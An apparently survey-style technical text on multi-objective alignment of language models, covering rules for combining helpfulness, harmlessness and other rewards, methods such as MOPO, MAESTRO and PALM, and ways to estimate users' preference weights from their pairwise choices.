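Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter who cares about time, cost and comfort. A daily commuter might want a good balance over the month, and could alternate between an expensive taxi and a slow bus. One who wanted each journey to be balanced would need a different plan.

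A reader who asks a question once is like the second commuter. They get either a full answer or a refusal, never the average of (0.5, 0.5), and a reader who is refused gains little from someone else's full answer. For this reader, it makes more sense to combine each response's scores before averaging across responses. Averaging first suits someone responsible for many responses, such as a developer who cares about the total harm from millions of conversations.

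Combining first also has a problem, because prompts call for different kinds of response. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the best response may be a refusal with a helpfulness score of 0. The worst-objective rule then rates the refusal no higher than detailed instructions with a harmlessness score of 0. Averaging first avoids this, since a policy can refuse that request, fully answer one about pancakes, and do well on both averages. Combining first works only if the scores already account for what each prompt calls for, such as by giving a good refusal some credit for helpfulness when nothing more helpful would be safe.

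Some papers average the rewards before combining them and others combine them first, not always explicitly. Roijers and colleagues define a scalarisation function as a function of a policy's average reward vector, and point out that if it is non-linear, the best policy may have to randomise even when the weights are known. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) combines the scores of each response and then averages the results. Xiong and Singh introduce their rule as a formula for single responses, but their algorithm applies it to averages.

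Linear weights therefore miss nothing when the objectives are averages. At least one policy that maximises the worst average is always on the front, and some weights make it optimal. Grand-Clément rewrites the minimum of several scores as the lowest weighted sum that any weights could give, so maximising the worst average means maximising the weighted sum under the least favourable weights. A developer can't write these weights down in advance, because they depend on which rewards are achievable.

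The claim is right about single responses. A developer who wants B can use $\min(r_1, r_2)$ as the reward and train as usual. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy then writes B 96% of the time. With a weighted sum, B's share is never more than 16%, which it reaches at equal weights.

### Between the sum and the minimum

The weighted sum lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another, and the minimum allows no compensation at all. Xiong and Singh use a family of rules from social choice theory that covers the range between them, the weighted p-norm:

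$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i z_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

Here the $z_i$ are the scores, which must not be negative, and the $\alpha_i$ are weights that sum to one. At $p = 1$ the formula is the weighted sum. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity the formula approaches the lowest score and the weights stop mattering. The table shows the values for equal weights.

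| Rule | A or C alone | B alone | Coin flip between A and C, combining first | Coin flip between A and C, averaging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ (weighted sum) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

For single responses, B scores higher than A and C once $p$ falls below about 0.76. For averages, B is never the best choice, but a lower $p$ still changes the result when the weights are unequal. With weights of (0.6, 0.4) and no KL penalty, always writing A maximises the weighted sum, whereas at $p = 0.5$ the best policy writes A 69% of the time and C 31%. That mixture also maximises a weighted sum with weights of (0.5, 0.5). In general, the weights in a p-norm differ from the linear weights that lead to the same policy.

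### MOPO: a sequence of weighted sums

The geometric-mean formula for combining single-objective policies works only for weighted sums. For any other $p$, the obvious approach is to train from scratch on the combined reward, and again whenever $p$ or the weights change. Xiong and Singh avoid this with MOPO (Multi-Objective Projection Optimization), which turns the non-linear goal into a series of linear ones.

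The method first replaces maximising the p-norm with reaching a target set, which contains every reward vector whose p-norm is at least some number $c$. It then minimises the distance between the policy's average reward vector and this set. If $c$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve, a policy that reaches the set also maximises the p-norm. If $c$ is lower, many policies have a distance of zero, and the method does not distinguish between them. For the minimum rule, a $c$ close to the best achievable value provably leads to a policy close to the best.

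Each round of MOPO has three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current linear weights.
2. Estimate its average reward vector and update the running average over all rounds.
3. Find the point in the target set nearest to the running average. The direction from the average to this point, rescaled to sum to one, gives the next weights.

Suppose the target is a score of at least 0.5 on both objectives, there is no KL penalty, and the first round returns A. The average score is then (1, 0), and the nearest point in the target set is (1, 0.5). These points differ only in harmlessness, so the second round puts all the weight on harmlessness and returns C. The average becomes (0.5, 0.5), which is in the target set. The final policy chooses at random between the two rounds' policies, so it writes A half the time and C half the time.

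When $p = 1$ and $c$ is large enough, the direction is the same in every round, so MOPO is ordinary training on a weighted sum. For other values of $p$, the distance to the target set approaches the smallest achievable distance as the number of rounds grows, apart from an error caused by limited comparison data.

The experiments use a simpler version of MOPO that averages the directions instead of the reward vectors. In each round, it uses MOD, which combines the single-objective models' next-token probabilities, to get a policy for the averaged weights. This requires no further training once the single-objective policies exist. MOPO's output is therefore a MOD policy for a particular set of linear weights, and the non-linear goal only determines which weights are used.

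Xiong and Singh started from Llama 2 7B, trained one policy each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and ran MOPO for seven rounds, using 100 samples to estimate each reward vector. The table gives the distances to the target set (lower is better) for $p = 0.5$. The first weight is for harmlessness.

| Weights | Helpfulness: MOPO | Helpfulness: MOD | Helpfulness: soups | Humour: MOPO | Humour: MOD | Humour: soups |
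|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.335 | 0.337 | 0.362 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 0.578 | 0.572 | 0.678 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.882 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 0.630 | 0.722 | 0.860 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 0.217 | 0.396 | 0.391 |

MOPO is well ahead at several weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. For harmlessness and humour, three of the five comparisons with MOD are near-ties, and MOD wins one of them, 0.572 to 0.578. The paper reports no error bars, so gaps this small are weak evidence that either method is better.

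The large gaps also need careful interpretation, because the score is the distance that MOPO minimises. MOD and soups used the p-norm weights as if they were linear weights, and neither method is designed to reach the target set. The results show that MOPO's search finds better linear weights for this goal than the reused p-norm weights, but not that people would prefer its responses.

A fourth method, which trained directly on the p-norm of each response's scores, mostly did far worse, with distances from 0.555 to 2.411. Xiong and Singh had to replace negative scores with zero to apply the formula, and they suspect this left the policy with nothing to learn from when its scores were negative. The method also trained for a somewhat different goal than the one evaluated, because it combined each response's scores before averaging across responses, while the evaluation averaged first.

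For the minimum rule, the paper compared MOPO with max-min RLHF, a method originally designed for the worst-off group of people, by the lower of the two average rewards. MOPO scored higher on harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135), but lower on harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146). The paper describes MOPO's performance as "stable and better", although each method won once by the paper's own criterion. In the second case, max-min RLHF also came closer to MOPO's target of 1.5 on both objectives, with a distance of 0.35 against 0.45.

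### Whether the rule matters in practice

Williams compared seven rules for combining scores, more than anyone else discussed here. The study used GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare pairs of responses on 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and trained a separate preference model for each principle. The rules for combining the models' scores were a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, a low quantile, the median, a geometric mean, and an average with a penalty for disagreement between the models.

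All the rules beat a single preference model trained on general principles, but they hardly differed from one another. Six of them predicted human choices about equally well (the disagreement penalty was left out of this test). When GPT-4-Turbo judged GPT-2-medium models trained with the different rules, the differences were indistinguishable from noise.

This may reflect the test more than the rules. If one response beats another on every principle, any rule that rewards higher scores will rank it at least as high, so the rules can disagree only when principles conflict. Some of the 12 principles were fairly strongly correlated, and the prompts were not chosen to bring out conflicts. The judge also decided which response was better overall, which might not reveal that one model had a better worst score and another a better average. A sharper test would use prompts like the one in the running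 example, where a full answer, a hedged answer and a refusal each win under some rule, and would report results for each objective separately.

Williams fitted the weighted sum's weights to a dataset of human choices. Sycophancy was the only principle to get a negative weight, which suggests that the annotators preferred more sycophantic responses. A developer could set this weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new data. Doing so made the combined score slightly worse at predicting the annotators' choices, but it may have brought the score closer to what the developer wanted.

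## What it can mean that the weights are not known

Williams's weights came from people's choices, but many other papers describe their weights as unknown, dynamic or adaptive without estimating anything about people. These terms cover four situations, which differ in where the weights come from.

| Situation | When the weights are settled | What they are based on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights supplied after training | Once the policies exist | A stated number, such as a price or a slider position |
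| Weights nobody can state | Never, at least explicitly | Someone compares finished policies and picks one |
| Weights estimated from choices | Before or during training | Records of what people preferred |
| Weights adjusted by the training algorithm | Continually during training | Statistics of the rewards, or gradients |

Of the four cases, only estimating weights from choices is a way to learn what people want. The next section explains how to do it, and this section covers the other three.

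### Six scenarios

Roijers and colleagues use the example of a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low. Suppose economists can put a price on commuters' lost time, and the operator pays for pollution by buying credits on an open market, so both objectives can be converted into money. The price of credits keeps changing, and the system may be too complex to replan every day. The operator can instead compute in advance a set of plans that includes a best plan for every possible price, then pick the one that matches today's price. In this unknown weights scenario, the operator never has to estimate the weights, because the market price determines them and is known before anyone needs to choose a plan.

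In the decision support scenario, no such price exists. The economists may be unable to put a price on lost time, or on a beautiful view that a new train line would spoil. Roijers and colleagues object to estimating the value of the view from the fall in nearby house prices, because this forces people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. So the planners compute a set of plans as before, and people choose from it. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a seriously ill patient who wants a good chance of a cure and few side effects. The patient would struggle to write down a formula for every possible trade-off, but can compare the treatments on offer.

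The computation is the same in both scenarios, and only the final selection differs. A selection reveals only a little about the person's priorities. In the running example, if someone weighs the objectives linearly and picks the full answer A over the refusal C, we can infer only that their weight on helpfulness is at least a half.

Roijers and colleagues' third scenario is the known weights scenario, in which one policy is enough. Hayes and colleagues add three more:

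- In interactive decision support, the system asks the user to rank possible solutions while it is still learning, and uses the answers to work out their preferences. A travel planner might do this for comfort, which is harder to specify than cost. This is a case of estimating weights from choices.
- In the dynamic utility function scenario, preferences change over time. A new government may have different priorities for military spending, and a set of plans computed in advance lets it switch without a period of poor decisions.
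- In review and adjust, users pick a solution, inspect it and may change their minds, even about the list of objectives. Planners who treat a city's pollution as one objective might see from a map that levels are high around a school, and add a separate objective for sensitive areas.

None of the six scenarios covers weights that a training algorithm adjusts to aid training. This is easy to miss because Roijers and colleagues also use the word "dynamic", but for weights that change with outside conditions while the system is running, such as a fluctuating price. In recent papers on language models, "dynamic weighting" usually means that the weights change with the stage of training.

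### What counts as a solution

Someone who doesn't know the weights might ask for the whole Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues call this the axiomatic approach, because it assumes the front is the right answer regardless of how it will be used. They prefer a utility-based approach, based on the fact that someone will eventually use one policy. To choose it, the user has to turn its reward vector into a single level of satisfaction, or utility, even if only in their head. A solution is then a coverage set, meaning any set of policies that includes a best one for every utility function the user might have. What the set must contain depends on what is already known about the user.

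The table gives the smallest coverage set for the running example under different assumptions, with average rewards and no KL penalty.

| What is known about the user | Policy must always write the same response | Policy may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights of (0.8, 0.2) | A | A |
| Linear weights, with more than half on helpfulness | A | A |
| Linear weights, otherwise unknown | A and C | A and C |
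| Only that more of either objective is better | A, B and C | A and C, plus mixtures of them |

Knowing that a user cares more about helpfulness than harmlessness is enough to choose an answer here, even without exact weights. The hedged answer B matters only if the utility function may be non-linear and the policy can't randomise. Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend collecting whatever is known about the user and deciding which kinds of policy are acceptable before choosing an algorithm. A developer who skips this step may use a lot of computation on trade-offs that no user would want.

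With a KL penalty, A and C are no longer enough, because each weight vector has its own optimal policy and an exact coverage set for all linear weights would be infinite. In practice, a developer can train one model that takes the weights as an input, or keep a few policies so that at least one is close enough to optimal for any given weighting.

### One policy that reads the weights

Lee and colleagues' model, which answered a question about hunting in three different ways, takes its weights as an input. Their method, MAESTRO, puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" at the start of the prompt. During training, the program draws a weight vector at random, writes it into the prompt, and uses the same weights to add up the rewards for the response. The model gradually learns how the weights should change its responses. Among other methods, Panacea builds the weights into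 small trainable layers added to the model, and Rewards-in-Context writes target scores into the prompt instead of weights.

Earlier methods that draw weights at random fix the distribution in advance. Lee and colleagues found that no single distribution worked in every case. Drawing mostly near equal weights worked well enough for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same distribution collapsed the range of trade-offs, and drawing mostly near the extremes restored it.

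MAESTRO adjusts the distribution as it trains. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over weight vectors, with one parameter per objective. Each round has two steps:

1. Draw weights from the current distribution, test the policy on a few prompts, and shift the distribution towards weightings with low weighted scores. This part of the program is called the adversary.
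2. Draw new weights from the shifted distribution and train the policy on them.

The adversary uses a distribution instead of the single worst weighting, because the worst weighting can jump around as the policy improves.

However, a low score does not always mean that the policy could do better. In the running example without a KL penalty, no policy can score above 0.5 at equal weights, while the best score at either extreme is 1. An adversary that selects for low scores would keep favouring equal weights even if the policy were already optimal there. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable score would avoid this, but it would require finding that best score for each weighting, which is the work the method is meant to avoid.

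MAESTRO still works well in practice. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two dialogue datasets and a summarisation task and compared methods by hypervolume, the size of the region of reward space that a front dominates. MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives in their main comparison. On both BeaverTails pairs, the lowest score across weightings was also higher with MAESTRO than with any other method. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for eleven separate runs, each with one weighting.

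Two further tests suggest that the model learned more than the quirks of its reward models. When Lee and colleagues scored the existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context collapsed. They also took a policy trained on one pair of objectives and used only the prompt to make it balance the other pair. It covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the original model's range with the same prompts.

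None of the weightings in training came from users, so if the Dirichlet distribution ends up concentrated around (0.3, 0.7), that is because the policy scored poorly at that weighting, not because many people want that balance.

### A few policies that cover every weighting

Kim and colleagues ask how many separate policies a provider needs. Write $J_w(\pi)$ for a policy's weighted average reward minus its KL penalty, and $\text{opt}_w$ for the highest value that any policy can reach at weights $w$. A portfolio is a set of policies that contains, for every $w$, at least one with

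$$J_w(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{opt}_w - \delta.$$

The tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the proportional and absolute losses that the provider is willing to accept.

A small portfolio of policies can perform well across all weightings. In the running example with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy trained only for helpfulness reaches 99.6% of the best possible value at weights of (0.75, 0.25), but only 82% at equal weights. Adding a policy trained at equal weights and one trained only for harmlessness gives a portfolio of three that reaches at least 94% of the best value at every weighting.

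Checking this directly would mean training a policy for each weighting to find the best value. Kim and colleagues' algorithm, PALM, avoids most of this training by calculating upper bounds. For any fixed policy, $J_w(\pi)$ is linear in the weights, so the best value over all policies is a convex function of the weights. Between two weightings whose best values are known, this function can't rise above the straight line between those values. In the example, the best values are 0.476 at equal weights and 0.890 at (1, 0), so the best value at (0.75, 0.25) is at most 0.683. The helpfulness-only policy gets 0.641 there, so PALM could certify that it reaches at least 93% of the best value without training another policy.

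The paper also proves a limit on the number of policies. With $d$ objectives and two parameters $\mu$ and $\alpha$ that control how fine the grid of weightings is, PALM returns at most

$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

policies. This is a very loose limit. For two objectives with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it allows more than 550 policies, and the guaranteed proportional loss is still as high as 20%, with an absolute loss on top.

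The experiments needed far fewer. On HelpSteer, a dataset for which Kim and colleagues used four reward dimensions, the grid had 14,911 weightings, and PALM trained 11 or 12 policies and kept five. The reduction was much smaller on a mathematics task with two rewards, where the grid had only 13 weightings and PALM trained between 6 and 13 policies and kept three. Its portfolios generally had a smaller worst-case loss than the same number of policies trained on evenly spaced or random weightings. But PALM trained more policies than these alternatives did, so the comparison favours it if storing and serving models takes more resources than training them, and less clearly if training takes more.

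Spacing the weights evenly can add a model to the portfolio that behaves almost like one already there. In one example, Kim and colleagues asked models whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The model with equal weights gave almost the same answer as a model with all the weight on one reward. PALM chose weights of about (0.70, 0.30) for its middle model, which gave a different answer from the models at both extremes.

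The portfolio is guaranteed to contain a good policy for each weighting, but the guarantee doesn't identify which policy a particular person would want. People who can state their weights can look up the best match, while others may compare sample responses and pick a favourite, as in the decision support scenario. Kim and colleagues present this as an alternative to estimating each user's weights, which requires preference data from every user. Such data may be costly, noisy or soon out of date.

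### Weights that help training

Some objectives are easier to learn than others, so training with fixed weights can spend effort on an objective the model has already mastered. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two remedies.

The one for developers who have chosen their weights leaves those weights alone. After each training step, it checks whether the model has reached a new trade-off that earlier versions did not dominate. It then multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger if the new trade-off adds more hypervolume. The ratio between the objectives stays the same. (Standard GRPO's normalisation would cancel a factor shared by all responses.)

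The other method assumes no human preferences. It starts with equal weights and updates them at every step, which leads to final weights of

$$w_i^{\text{final}} \;\propto\; w_i^{\text{start}} \exp\Big(\sum_t \tau_t\, I_{i,t}\Big).$$

Here $\tau_t$ is a step size and $I_{i,t}$ measures the influence of objective $i$ at step $t$. The influence is the dot product of the gradient for objective $i$ and the sum of the gradients for all the objectives. The gradient for an objective is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would improve that objective fastest. An objective gains weight if improving it also improves the others, or if its own gradient is still large.

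These final weights don't represent anyone's preferences. Two developers with opposite priorities who used the same model and reward functions would get the same weights, apart from randomness in training. If a developer switched to a different model, the weights would probably change even if the developer's priorities didn't.

The results also suggest that a learned weight need not measure how much someone cares about an objective. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. The weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2 because the model quickly learned to be concise. Yet with GRPO, responses averaged 650 tokens, compared with 861 under fixed equal weights, and accuracy was slightly higher (83.6% against 83.0%). If the lower weight had meant that someone cared less about brevity, one would expect longer responses.

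*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that is quicker to compute. It sets each weight in proportion to the reward's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean over the current batch of responses. He and colleagues reason that once a model has mastered an objective, its scores on that objective bunch together and the remaining differences are mostly noise. *DVAO* (2026) similarly gives more weight to objectives whose rewards vary more. In He and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, adding SAW to GRPO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.55% to 33.53%, but made almost no difference to a model twice the size (36.27% to 36.35%). SAW added less than 3% to training time, while the gradient method of Lu and colleagues added about 160% to 190%.

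SAW lets a developer specify priority weights separately from the weights it computes, but training uses the product of the two. Suppose a developer cares twice as much about correctness as about format. Correctness scores have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.09, and format scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The coefficients of variation are 0.1 and 0.5, so SAW weights format five times as heavily as correctness. After multiplying by the developer's priorities, the weights still favour format by 5 to 2. This may be harmless if the model can eventually do well on both objectives, but if they conflict, the developer may not get the trade-off they asked for.

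The coefficient of variation also changes when someone adds a constant to a reward, as He and colleagues acknowledge. That constant is arbitrary, so a number that depends on it can't measure people's preferences.

### Meta-Aligner's preference network

The case is less obvious when a neural network produces the weights and the paper calls them preferences. In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a small network to read each prompt and output a weight vector. The language model receives these weights as an additional input when it responds. Reward models score the responses, and the language model trains on the best 70%. The weight network then learns from two signals.

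One is a target calculated from the scores. If a response gets scores $r_1, \dots, r_m$, the target weight for objective $k$ is

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\exp(r_1/\tau) + \dots + \exp(r_m/\tau)},$$

with $\tau = 0.5$ in the main experiments. For the full answer A, with scores of (1, 0), the target is about (0.88, 0.12). For the refusal C it is the reverse, and for B it is (0.5, 0.5). So the target describes the response that the model happened to write. If the model fully answers a dangerous request, the target for that prompt puts most of the weight on helpfulness, whether or not anyone would want it to.

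The target also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model. Adding five to every helpfulness score would raise the target weight on helpfulness for B from 0.5 to more than 0.999.

The other signal favours weights that make the selected responses more probable under the current language model. Xu and colleagues describe these as preferences that are "easy" for the policy to interpret and use. That may be a good property in a training signal, but it describes the language model rather than its users.

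An ablation supports treating the weights as a training aid. When Xu and colleagues took the weights directly from the reward scores, the results were worse than with random weights, and the full method did better than both. On the dialogue task, its fronts were on the outer edge for harmlessness against helpfulness and for helpfulness against humour. Xu and colleagues supplied a range of weights to draw these fronts, so they evaluated a policy that is given its weights from outside, like MAESTRO. They did not test whether the network's own weights predict what people choose, though such a test would be possible. Without it, there is little reason to think that the network has learned which balance people want for each prompt.

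### A slider, a fixed mix and a fitted profile

With a slider between helpfulness and caution, users supply the weights after training. The system doesn't need to learn anything about users in advance, but it needs a policy for every position of the slider. Many users will probably move the slider until they like the responses, which is closer to decision support. The final position then depends as much on the model as on the user. In the running example, a user who wants the full answer A about 79% of the time would set the helpfulness weight to 0.6 if $\beta = 0.1$, but to about 0.507 if $\beta = 0.01$. A company that saved slider positions from one model and applied them to the next could get the trade-off badly wrong.

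A developer's fixed mix is a case of known weights because it is set before training, whether it reflects the developer's own priorities or a guess about what users want. If the developer chose the mix by training models with several mixes and keeping the model that gave the best responses, that choice was a case of decision support.

A fitted user profile contains weights estimated from that user's choices. The estimates can be wrong, and further choices can show this. A system can write the weights into the prompt of a model like MAESTRO or use them to pick a policy from a portfolio. The model then responds as it would if the user had set the same weights on a slider.

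## Estimating weights from people's choices

Fitting a user profile requires a record of the user's choices between responses. If each response has a known reward vector and the user's overall reward is a weighted sum of the objectives, estimating the weights is a standard statistical problem.

### Fitting weights to known reward functions

Take two responses to the same prompt, and let $d$ be the first one's reward vector minus the second one's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing the first response equal the difference in the user's overall reward:

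$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = w \cdot d = w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_m d_m.$$

Logistic regression without a constant term finds the $w$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. The log-likelihood is concave, so every local maximum is also global, and standard software finds the best weights quickly.

Suppose a user picks the full answer A over the refusal C 70% of the time. The difference is (1, −1), and 70% corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. In other pairs, the first response is better by 1 on both objectives. The user picks it 90% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.20. So

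$$w_1 - w_2 = 0.85, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 2.20,$$

which gives weights of about (1.52, 0.67), or (0.69, 0.31) after dividing by their sum. For this user, a unit of helpfulness counts about 2.3 times as much as a unit of harmlessness.

Further choices can test this estimate. Subtracting the hedged answer B's scores from A's gives (0.6, −0.4), so the estimate implies that the user would pick A over B 66% of the time. If the true rate were 30%, the scores, the weights or the assumption of a weighted sum would have to be wrong.

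Small samples give rough estimates. If the percentages came from 10 choices of each kind, the standard error of each weight would be about 0.63, and we could hardly rule out that the user ignores harmlessness. With 100 choices of each kind, it would be about 0.20. A short record may also contain no inconsistent choices, in which case the best-fitting weights are infinite, because larger weights always fit a little better. The usual remedy is a penalty on the squared length of $w$, which keeps the weights finite and pulls them towards zero when there is little data.

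More data doesn't help separate the weights if every pair differs in the same way. Suppose every pair in the record had a difference of (1, 1). From the 90% figure, we could then infer only that the weights sum to 2.20, because weights of (2.20, 0), (1.10, 1.10) and (0, 2.20) all predict the same choices. We can recover every weight only if the differences vary in as many independent directions as there are objectives.

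Real data is rarely this bad, but it can come close. If the more helpful response is usually also the more harmless one, we can estimate the sum of the weights from people's choices much more precisely than the balance between them. Williams fitted weights to 12 principles, some of which were fairly strongly correlated, so the individual weights are probably less certain than their total.

### Strength of preference and consistency

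Dividing the weights by their sum discards their overall size. A second user with weights of (3.04, 1.35) has the same balance as the first but picks A over C 84% of the time instead of 70%. This user may care twice as much about both objectives, or may just read more carefully and make fewer careless choices. The choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone. (Pooling several people's choices can also shrink the weights, since disagreement between people brings the percentages closer to 50%.)

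Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, explicitly model the noise in people's choices by multiplying the difference in reward by a consistency parameter. They treat this parameter as known and the same for all users, because only its product with the weights affects the choices.

The size of the fitted weights matters if a developer uses them in training. With the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes A and C equally often, the raw weights (1.52, 0.67) make A about 4,800 times as likely as C. The normalised weights (0.69, 0.31) make it 47 times as likely. Without normalisation, a careful reader would get a more extreme policy than a careless reader with the same priorities.

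### Asking people which objective mattered

Xiong and Singh estimate weights from a different kind of report. People name the objective on which two responses differ most, and a softmax model (logistic regression with more than two possible outcomes) turns these reports into weights. The idea is that people report an objective more often if it matters more to them. In a simple version of such a model, the chance that someone names objective $i$ is

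$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\alpha_i |d_i|)}{\exp(\alpha_1 |d_1|) + \dots + \exp(\alpha_m |d_m|)},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight and $|d_i|$ is the size of the gap on that objective. If two responses differ by 1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a user names helpfulness 60% of the time, then $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 = 0.41$. Weights that sum to one must then be about (0.70, 0.30).

This works even when every difference is (1, 1), where the balance can't be estimated from choices alone. The formula has to include the gaps because how often people name each objective also depends on which pairs they see. In a dataset with few harmful responses, people would rarely name harmlessness, however much they cared about it.

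The method assumes more about people than logistic regression on choices does. They must know which objective determined their choice and report it honestly, and their reports must follow the softmax formula. Someone who names safety because it sounds responsible would get a high weight on harmlessness, even if they nearly always chose the more helpful response. A developer could detect this by collecting both choices and reports and checking whether they give similar weights.

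Xiong and Singh incorporate the estimated weights into their theoretical analysis of MOPO, their method for non-linear goals. The analysis guarantees that the average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero over many rounds, but it does not show whether people's reports fit the model. In the experiments that compared MOPO with other methods, Xiong and Singh set the weights by hand. The only empirical claim in the abstract of the ICML conference version is that the algorithm needs almost no further training.

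Shapira, Xiong and Singh say they have shown that a logistic model can learn the weights from people's choice of objective. Their undated summary of this research, *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, gives no figures for how accurate the weights are. The estimator is a reasonable idea, but there is not yet good evidence that it works on real people.

### Learning the reward functions as well

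So far someone has had to choose the objectives and supply a reward function for each. In 2025, three teams proposed learning the reward functions from people's choices too, using essentially the same model:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi$ is a neural network that gives each response a short list of scores. All users share it, and each user $u$ has their own weights $w_u$. Training requires a record of who made each choice, although an anonymous ID is enough.

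*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PReF, which arranges people's choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. The method assumes that the log-odds in each cell are a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses on the same few base reward functions, using that user's weights. Because the weights and the reward functions are both unknown and are multiplied together, the log-likelihood is no longer concave, and the fit can get stuck in a poor solution.

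PReF therefore works in two stages:

1. Approximate the table of raw choices by a product of two smaller tables, one for users and one for pairs, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. This gives a starting point.
2. Adjust both parts to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on long weight vectors.

Leaving out either the starting point or the penalty made the results vary much more between training runs. For a new user, PReF keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only the weights, so the problem is ordinary logistic regression again. (The same table can result from different sets of base functions, a problem for anyone who wants to interpret them as objectives.)

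*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one during the fit. In the worked example with fixed scores, this would give weights of (0.92, 0.08), whereas normalising after the fit gives (0.69, 0.31). Weights that sum to one always predict 73% for a difference of (1, 1), so the 90% figure has no effect on the fit, and only the balance between the weights can be adjusted to match the 70%. LoRe learns its reward functions, so their scale can adjust to the average user. But a user whose choices are much more consistent than average could still appear to have more lopsided priorities than they do.

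At Google DeepMind, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, asked how best to collect the training data. Suppose $m$ people each make $n$ choices. For a given model, the gap between its average error in training and its average error on the whole population is, with high probability, at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

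when $m$ is large. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of the model's error across one person's choices, $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of its average error across people, and $c$ depends on the level of confidence. More choices per person reduce only the term for variation within people. More people reduce both, so the bound for a fixed number of choices is lowest when every choice comes from a new draw from the population. However, a single choice reveals little about that person's own weights, and a developer who wants to learn shared reward functions will probably need several choices from each person.

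None of these methods requires people to explain their choices, unlike Xiong and Singh's reports.

### How well the weights predict new choices

Much of the evidence comes from simulated users, because researchers can easily vary how much they disagree. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 features that a program can compute, such as a response's length and its number of adverbs, and made each simulated user like or dislike each feature. Their model had to learn useful features from the users' choices. After 10 choices from a new user, it predicted that user's further choices with about 70% accuracy.

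They also fine-tuned only the final layer of an ordinary reward model for each user, which did no better than using one reward model for everyone. This suggests that features learned without data on who made each choice miss much of what people disagree about. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same 10 choices in their prompts, did no better than chance. Both models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

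Shenfeld and colleagues built a dataset of 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as a preference for short or formal responses. They compared PReF with two earlier ways to personalise a reward model. VPL summarises a user's choices in a vector that the reward model takes as input, and PAL represents the user as a point and gives higher rewards to responses closer to it. They used a language model to judge how often the personalised responses beat unpersonalised ones.

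| Choices from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

With five choices, PReF and VPL are about equal. PReF then improves while VPL levels off.

Another test compared estimated weights with people's written descriptions of how they wanted a model to behave. The descriptions came from participants in PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models. Responses based on these descriptions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses did so 76.7% of the time with five choices and 80.2% with ten, which suggests that a few choices can be more useful than a user's own description. But a language model supplied much of the preference data and judged the responses, so the simulated users may have wanted something different from the participants who wrote the descriptions.

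Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using base functions learned from the 84 simulated users. Each volunteer chose between two responses 30 times. PReF estimated the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices, and the last 15 were between a default GPT-4o response and a version personalised with those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

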